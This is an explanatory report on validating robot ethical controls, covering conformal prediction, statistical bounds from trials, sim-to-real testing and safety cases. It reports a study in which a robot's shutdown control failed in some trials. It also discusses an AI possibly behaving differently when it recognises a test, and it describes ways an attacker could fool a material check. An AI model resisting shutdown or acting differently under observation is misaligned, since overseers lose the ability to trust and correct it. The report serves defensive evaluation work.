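Silently dropping a command presumably gives an attacker less information than explaining the refusal would. But the attacker can still see that the robot hasn't moved the cube, and could try many wordings to find one that works. The lack of explanation also means an honest user can't tell a refusal from a malfunction.

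### Measuring uncertainty with conformal prediction

A language model can give a high score to a wrong answer, so its scores alone can't show whether a check is certain. KnowDanger takes its method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that measures how low the right answer sometimes scores in past cases with known answers.

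In a small example, testers show a model nine cubes and record the score it gives to the correct material each time: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. They want the correct material's score to meet a threshold at least 80% of the time, so the allowed error rate ε is 0.2. With N past cases, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the highest. Here that position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.35.

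A new cube then gets 0.55 for aluminum, 0.40 for uranium and 0.05 for any other metal. Two materials reach the threshold, so the result is uncertain. If only aluminum had reached it, the check would have treated the cube as aluminum.

If the new cube comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct material is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It misses the threshold only in the bottom two places, so it meets the threshold 80% of the time.

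Ren and colleagues calibrated their method with 400 cases. When more than one option remained, their robot asked a person to choose, for example whether to put the plastic or the metal bowl in the microwave. Their guarantee assumes that the person answers accurately. Somebody trying to smuggle uranium would lie and say it was aluminum, which is a good reason for KnowDanger to use a measurement instead.

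The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, a condition an adversary can break by finding a case unlike any of them. Even when that condition is met, the guarantee holds only on average. If one cube in a hundred is uranium, a system that confidently labelled every cube aluminum would be right 99% of the time, so it would meet a 95% target while missing all the uranium.

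Developers could reduce this problem by calibrating separately on dangerous objects. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method. A person flags unsafe robot behaviour, and the method identifies a region of situations that should contain a chosen share of future errors. The target therefore applies to failures rather than to the average case.

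KnowDanger also includes a reasoning step from *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024), in which a language model consults a knowledge base to decide which interpretation is reasonable. Liang and colleagues found that combining this step with conformal prediction kept the statistical guarantee while the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions. This is useful for ordinary ambiguity but riskier here, because the reasonable guess about a metal cube is that it isn't uranium, and an attacker benefits if the system relies on that guess instead of testing the cube.

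### Aluminum or uranium

The team's demonstration uses Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with an aluminum cube, a uranium cube, a scale, a Geiger counter and a shipping container. KnowDanger runs a test only if its expected value exceeds its cost:

P(the decision changes) × impact > cost of testing

Suppose the scores in the example are also fair estimates of probability. Without more information, the box would have to drop the command, so a test is valuable if it shows that the cube is aluminum and the job can go ahead. Finishing the job is worth 10 points in these invented figures.

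| Test | Chance that it changes the decision | Expected value | Cost | Run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take another photograph | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Weigh the cube | 55% | 5.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Send a sample to a laboratory | 55% | 5.5 | 50 | No |

Weighing works because uranium is about seven times as dense as aluminum. A solid cube with 5 cm sides weighs about 340 g in aluminum and 2.4 kg in uranium. Tungsten has almost the same density as uranium, so a heavy cube also needs to be tested with the Geiger counter.

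An attacker could exploit the order of the tests. A hollow uranium cube with walls a little over a millimetre thick would also weigh 340 g. If the scale reading is enough for the check to identify the cube as aluminum, the robot loads it without using the Geiger counter. Paint could be even more effective. If the cube looks so much like a toy that "uranium" falls below the threshold at the start, the procedure skips every measurement and goes straight to execution.

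The uranium case also suits the method unusually well because the question can be settled with inexpensive instruments, whereas no instrument measures whether a patient has agreed to let a robot photograph her.

An earlier robot, described in *Explore until Confident* (2024), gives some idea of how such a procedure performs. It looks around a building to answer a question and uses conformal prediction to decide when to stop. It answered correctly in four of six physical scenarios. With a simpler stopping rule, it also got four right but took more steps in two of them, so the trial suggests that conformal prediction saved time, but not that it improved accuracy.

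### What needs a physical prototype

| Claim | Where to test it | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The rules give the right verdict | Software | Feed in command sequences with known answers |
| The calibration holds | Software, with recorded sensor data | Count errors on new cases, with dangerous objects counted separately |
| Nothing returns over the link | Hardware | Try to send data back through every connection between the two sides |
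| The owner can't bypass the box | Hardware | Let outsiders try to open it, rewire it or replace its program |
| The sensors can identify the material | Hardware | Measure real objects, including disguised ones |
| The check finishes in time | Hardware | Time the whole path from command to motor |

Developers can test the rule logic in software alone, and can cover far more cases that way than with hardware. *GARV* (2026) describes a checker that expands a robot's high-level plan into detailed events before applying safety rules. In a software-only evaluation, the checker exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the expected verdict on the safe and openly unsafe plans. A similar test of the Asimov Box could run on a laptop.

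On that laptop, a one-way link would be only a programming convention. In hardware, the designers could use an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The two sides might still share a battery, a maintenance port or a wireless network, and any of these could carry a signal back. The user could also cut the cable to the motors and connect the black side to them directly. To prevent this, the motors could accept only commands with a cryptographic signature from the red side.

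The first TRIS had the kind of weaknesses that appear when a design is built. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, its radiation analyser sat outside the protected case, and one chip held data that the software authentication did not cover. *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) lists protections that a robot's checker could copy, including digital signatures and a way to verify that the firmware is the approved version.

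Real sensor readings take time because radiation arrives at random. Suppose the background gives 30 counts a minute and a weakly radioactive object raises this to 60. Over ten seconds, the counter would average 5 counts without the object and 10 with it, a difference that chance could easily hide. Over two minutes, it would average 60 and 120, which are easy to tell apart. A few millimetres of aluminum around the uranium would block most of its beta radiation and weaken the reading.

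The practical side of this is feasible. Los Alamos National Laboratory has fitted Spot robots with radiation detectors and found them well suited to surveying trucks. The Princeton group located an unknown radiation source in field measurements for *Robotic and Remote Inspections for Nuclear Safeguards, Verification, and Beyond* (Program on Science and Global Security, 2024).

A two-minute measurement does no harm while a robot stands still with a cube, but it would be far too slow for a robot approaching a person. The robot in the earlier stopping-distance example had 143 milliseconds for its check. The Asimov Box therefore looks better suited to approving tasks than to preventing collisions, which would require a faster safety system.

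### Evidence so far and the next tests

Glaser and colleagues presented an architecture, a checking procedure and a demonstration with a real robot and real instruments. They did not report the number of runs, error rates or decision times, or describe the electronics of the one-way link. The demonstration doesn't show how often KnowDanger would load the wrong cube or whether the separation would withstand an attack.

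The cheapest next step would be a software test with several hundred command sequences, some written by people trying to slip persuasive text past the checker. The team could then put the two sides on separate boards, connect them with the real link and feed the red side recorded sensor signals. This hardware-in-the-loop test would measure the added delay, and testers could cut the red side's power to see whether the motors stop.

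After that, Spot could handle a long series of cubes in random order, with nobody in the room knowing which was which. The series should include tungsten, hollow uranium and uranium inside an aluminum shell. The team should report both how many dangerous cubes the robot loaded and how many harmless ones it refused. Finally, outsiders should get a complete box and a week to defeat it. Joe Grand, a well-known hardware hacker named in the team's acknowledgements, would be an obvious person to ask.

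## What the test results can and cannot prove

If the Princeton team runs the blind series of cubes and the Asimov Box refuses all 30 dangerous ones, its failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in twenty. A box that fails one time in twenty would still refuse all 30 about a fifth of the time.

### What a clean record shows

If a control fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

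(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Statisticians call this the "Rule of Three". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates it with a new contrast agent for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound on the reaction rate is 1.8%. The older agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so this result could not show that the new agent was as safe as the old one.

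The bound means that if the failure rate were any higher than the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

Robotics researchers sometimes claim more than their tests can prove. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested a safety shield that replaces a robot's unsafe moves. The robot drove around a real room 18 times with the shield on and never hit anything, and they call the mechanism "fully effective". But 18 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of 15%. The trial is better evidence that the shield helps. With the shield off, the robot collided in 27.8% of runs, which corresponds to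 5 out of 18. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions happening in the unshielded runs would be only about 2%.

### When the control sometimes fails

When a control fails in some trials, the results give a lower bound on its failure rate as well as an upper one. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a shutdown control on a robot dog failed in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten physical trials are too few to show that the control works better on the real robot. The 95% confidence interval for the physical failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which includes the simulated rate of 52%. If the true physical rate were 52%, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing three or fewer failures in ten trials.

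Ten trials are therefore too few to tell whether the robot and the simulation differ. If the real robot had failed in 30 of 100 trials, the interval would have been 21% to 40%, and the difference would have been hard to attribute to chance. The Bristol robot's 58% success rate, from 33 runs, has an interval of roughly 40% to 75%.

### Why hardware trials run out

A hospital robot that passes thousands of patients a year needs a failure rate far below 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. At five minutes each, including resetting the room, the trials would take one robot 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days. Corsi and colleagues call it infeasible to test systems that need "five nines", or 99.999% reliability. By the same rule, that would take 300,000 clean trials.

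These figures are optimistic, because a good control can fail the test. A control that fails on average once in 20,000 trials fails half as often as the target of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Published studies use far fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that most base their success rates on about 20 to 40 physical trials. *DexDICE* (2026), a study of robot navigation, used 250 simulated trials and 10 physical ones for each method it compared. Even if a method succeeded in all 10 physical trials, its true failure rate could still be 26%.

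### Checking a simulation with paired trials

Simulation can supply the volume if physical trials check it. Badithela and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Choose a large number of situations at random and simulate all of them.
2. Pick a few of these at random and set them up on the real robot too, so that each has a pair of results.
3. Average the difference between the real and simulated results across the pairs.
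4. Add this average to the overall simulated result.

Suppose an ethical control fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated encounters. In 100 encounters run both in simulation and on the real robot, it fails three times in simulation and six times on the robot. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the original 2% gives a best estimate of 5% for the real failure rate. The estimate is less certain if the difference between the robot and the simulation varies widely from pair to pair.

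Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the arm's average score narrowed from about 19 percentage points to 16. The team would have needed over a quarter fewer physical trials than with hardware alone. When a second AI controlled the arm, the reduction was about a fifth. When they left out one difficult starting position, the real and simulated results no longer correlated, and the extra simulations provided no benefit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes estimates from physical trials alone as "statistically unreliable" and therefore uses a similar procedure for delicate manipulation tasks.

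A saving of 20 to 25% is useful, but it does not make 30,000 trials practical. Pairs are also weak evidence about rare failures. If the real and simulated results agree in all 100 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 3% of situations, which is 300 times the target rate. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by replaying the simulation's failures and near misses on hardware, but they will still miss any failure that the simulation never produces.

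Simulators may also be worst at predicting safety violations. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on a robot arm doing household tasks. It compared simulation with the real arm in 12 cases, with 30 runs on each side.

| What they measured | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| The arm completed the task | 0.91 |
| The arm completed the task safely | 0.88 |
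| The arm broke a safety rule | 0.09 |

The simulation ranked the three models correctly on safe task completion, but it did not predict how often each would break a safety rule. Some of the mismatch may be chance. Six violations in 30 runs, for example, fit a true rate anywhere from 8% to 39%. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Even so, the simulator's predictions here were worst for violation rates, the kind of number a developer needs to know how often an ethical control fails.

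### Using what engineers already know

The 3/n rule uses only the trial results. Engineers may have other evidence, such as a proof that the control's logic is correct, and Bayesian statistics can include it as a "prior", a statement of what they believed before testing. When Winkler and colleagues assume that the new contrast agent is probably about as safe as the old one, the same 167 patients give an upper limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

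An overconfident prior would make a control look safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by asking assessors for very little. In the simplest version, an assessor states a confidence θ that the control already meets an engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. The method then assumes the worst case that fits this statement. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least

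θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The following table applies the formula to a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, with an engineering goal of 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before testing that the control meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs slightly more trials than the 3/n rule requires. One who starts at 90% needs about a quarter as many, or 8,300, which is still too many for most prototypes. The starting figure also needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A high figure is easier to justify for a short list of fixed rules than for a neural network, which is a practical reason to keep an ethical control simple.

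### The assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations are wrong if the trials are not independent. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful tasks on its physical robot, which gives an upper bound of 8.2% on the failure rate if each task was a separate test. But the tasks covered only seven types of request. If tasks of the same type always end the same way, the robot has effectively passed only seven tests, and the bound is 35%. The correct bound is probably between the two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to account for this doubt in a Bayesian calculation for driverless cars. Testers can also make their trials more independent by changing the room, the lighting and the people each time.

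A trial should count as evidence about a control only if it included a situation the control is meant to handle. Peng and colleagues found that AI models that had not been trained on the tasks broke no safety rule in 78 to 83% of runs. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot arm never touched any of the objects in the task. If a hospital robot makes 30 trips down a corridor without a violation but meets a patient on only ten of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it breaks its patient rule is 26% instead of 9.5%.

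The tests also need to contain the same mix of situations as real use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a failure rate as the sum of failures across all possible situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Suppose the hospital robot's control fails in 1% of encounters in a quiet corridor and 20% in a crowded one. If 5% of the test encounters are in a crowded corridor, the measured failure rate is about 2%. At visiting time, when half the encounters are in a crowded corridor, the same robot's failure rate is 10.5%.

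Finally, the system must stay the same. Strictly speaking, a software update sets n back to zero. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a method for systems that keep changing, in which the risk of wrongly approving an update shrinks over time so that the total stays limited. For example, a developer could accept a 2.5% risk of error for the first update and halve it for each later one, which would keep the total below 5%. Later updates would therefore face stricter tests. With this schedule and a simple count of clean trials, the tenth update would need about 99,000 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

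### From obeying the rules to being ethical

Even a perfectly measured failure rate shows only how often a control broke its own rules. To get from there to a claim about ethics, a developer needs an argument like this:

1. The prototype obeyed its rules when tested.
2. The rules are right.
3. The tested situations are representative of real use.
4. The prototype matches the system that people will encounter.
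5. The AI behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
6. Therefore, the deployed system will behave ethically.

The conclusion is about behaviour, so it doesn't require the machine to understand right and wrong, which philosophers still dispute. It depends on every premise, but test results mainly support the first.

#### Are the rules right?

A rule that a machine can follow is narrower than the principle behind it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that programmers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. For example, "do not harm patients" might become "stay 0.5 m from people", but a robot can keep that distance and still harm a patient. Regulators can supply the weights for NASA's aircraft, which leaves part of this problem to them, but they can also be wrong.

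One reply is to validate the rules with the people they affect. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) recommend gathering ethical requirements from affected people, advocacy groups and the concerned public as well as from owners and users, and they list interactive prototypes among the methods. A physical prototype is especially useful because a patient may accept "half a metre" on a questionnaire and then step back when a robot passes that close. Lu and colleagues also want ethical requirements to be measurable where possible, and the hospital could count how many patients step back. The 3/n rule applies to people too. If none of 12 patients is startled, up to 22% of similar patients might still be.

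Consultation can't settle every disagreement. Patients may want the robot to keep its distance, while nurses may want it to squeeze past them to deliver medicine on time. Someone still has to choose, but after consultation they will at least know whom the choice affects.

Another reply is an ethical Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. Judges see ethical decisions, some made by the machine and some by a person, without knowing which are which. The machine passes if the judges can't tell them apart or, in another version, if they rate its decisions at least as highly as the person's. For the hospital robot, the judges could watch recordings of the robot, some under its own control and some under a nurse's remote control.

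This test is good at exposing decisions that almost everyone finds strange, such as leaving a patient without her wheelchair. Passing it is weaker evidence that the rules are right. A machine can pass by copying human prejudices, and one that was more patient than any nurse might fail because the judges could tell it was a machine. The result also depends on who the judges are, since a panel of ethicists might approve a distance that a physiotherapist would know is too small.

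#### Are the situations representative?

Testers can match a test to the situations they expect in real use, but not to those they don't foresee. A National Academies report describes how engineers hold back some objects during training to estimate how well a system notices unfamiliar ones. The estimate is valid only if the held-back objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter in use, and nobody can check this before deployment. The report recommends that a separate team collect the test data, so that the developers' blind spots don't carry over into the tests.

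Some dangerous situations are also impossible to stage faithfully. *HazardArena* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, used an unlit cigarette, a power strip with no mains supply, and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. These precautions are sensible, but a mannequin doesn't grab at the robot and an unlit cigarette gives off no heat or smoke, so the tests can't show how a control would respond to those signals.

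Monitoring after deployment is the best answer to this problem. A hundred hospital robots that each pass 50 patients a day would have 30,000 encounters in six days. The drawback is that these trials involve real patients, so the hospital could start with slow robots, a few wards and a member of staff nearby. Some governments offer a similar arrangement called a "regulatory sandbox". *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a small, time-limited trial in the real world under relaxed rules but with safeguards. The paper warns that a product that does well in a sandbox may not work well on a large scale or in a different context.

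Monitoring finds only the failures that somebody records. If a patient stumbles ten seconds after a robot has passed, the robot's log will show a normal run. The hospital would need to compare the robots' logs with its own records of falls and ask patients and nurses whether they have complaints.

#### Does the prototype match the deployed system?

A prototype may have a different processor, camera or set of brakes from the product. The developers can list these differences and either test the effect of each one or explain why it doesn't matter. For instance, if the camera is mounted 20 cm lower, a bed might block its view of people, whereas a different paint colour probably has no effect on the control.

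Testing on the final hardware removes many of these doubts, but not all. Thirty trials on one robot give little information about how robots from the same factory differ, and a robot's brakes will be worse after two years of use than on the day of the test. It is better to spread the trials across several robots, including a worn one.

#### Does the AI behave the same when tested?

Machines can behave differently during a test. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Measurements on the road helped to expose it. People wrote that software to cheat, but an AI might also learn, without anyone intending it, to respond to clues that it is in a test, such as camera images with no noise or a patient who always has the same name.

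The risk that a control will behave differently in tests than in real use depends on the type of control. A fixed rule that compares a distance with 0.5 m gives the same output for the same input, wherever the input comes from. A language model that reads a description of its surroundings has far more clues that it is being tested. Developers can make a test bench harder to recognise by adding recorded noise and ordinary working conditions. They can also compare how often the control intervenes in tests and in similar situations in real use.

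Where the control is separate from the AI, as an ethical governor is, engineers can avoid this problem by sending dangerous commands directly to the control. The control's test results then don't depend on how the AI behaved during the test.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning behind every safety claim. A small part of a case for the hospital robot might look like this:

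| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The control orders a stop when someone is too close | Proof or exhaustive software tests of the rule | An error in translating the rule into code |
| The robot detects people on these wards | Error rates measured there, including for people with walking frames | New equipment that hides people from the camera |
| The robot stops in time | Worst-case delay and braking distance on the final hardware | A software update or worn brakes |
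| The chosen distance is large enough | Trials with patients and physiotherapists | A move to a ward with frailer patients |

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, so even a thousand more tests of the rule would not support the claim in the last row. The table also shows when the hospital has to reopen the case, for example after moving the robot to another ward.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing the complete system may be enough to support a safety case where developers can automate the tests or have a realistic simulation that they trust. Driverless cars are harder to test this way because their surroundings vary so much.

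A safety case can still be wrong. The people who write it usually want to sell the product, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. An independent reviewer should be free to add rows to the table and to ask for tests that the developer would rather not run.

### Is a digital twin enough?

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep up to date with data from the particular machine it models. They use an "ethical digital twin" to check the machine's decisions against ethical requirements. If the twin were accurate enough, developers might not need physical trials of the control.

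There is a good case for relying on a digital twin. Many ethical failures are errors of judgement, such as putting the mission before a person, and a twin can reproduce these without any motors. Simulated tests are also usually faster and safer than physical ones, and patients and nurses can watch simulated scenes and object to a rule before it affects anyone. Bensalem and colleagues make simulation of the whole system central to their approach, but they combine it with statistical analysis and monitoring of the real system.

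The case against relying on a digital twin is that it contains only what its makers know about. Peng and colleagues' simulator was detailed enough to model contact and fluids, but its violation rates had almost no relation to the real ones. Engineers need physical evidence from the machine to show that a twin is accurate, because using the twin to validate itself would be circular.

The two statistical methods also require real-world data, and a better simulator only reduces the amount. In Badithela and colleagues' method, paired physical trials keep the result valid even when the simulator is poor. Tangri and Calliess report that the quality of the simulation affects how much data they need from the real environment, but not their safety guarantee.

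Any claim about what a machine will do to people therefore needs physical evidence. A digital twin is enough for narrower questions, such as whether two rules conflict or which of two rescue priorities a group of patients prefers. It can also help engineers choose which few physical trials to run. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating these where the simulation differs most from reality. For the hospital robot, that probably means testing hard braking in a crowded corridor, with worn brakes and a person in a padded suit.
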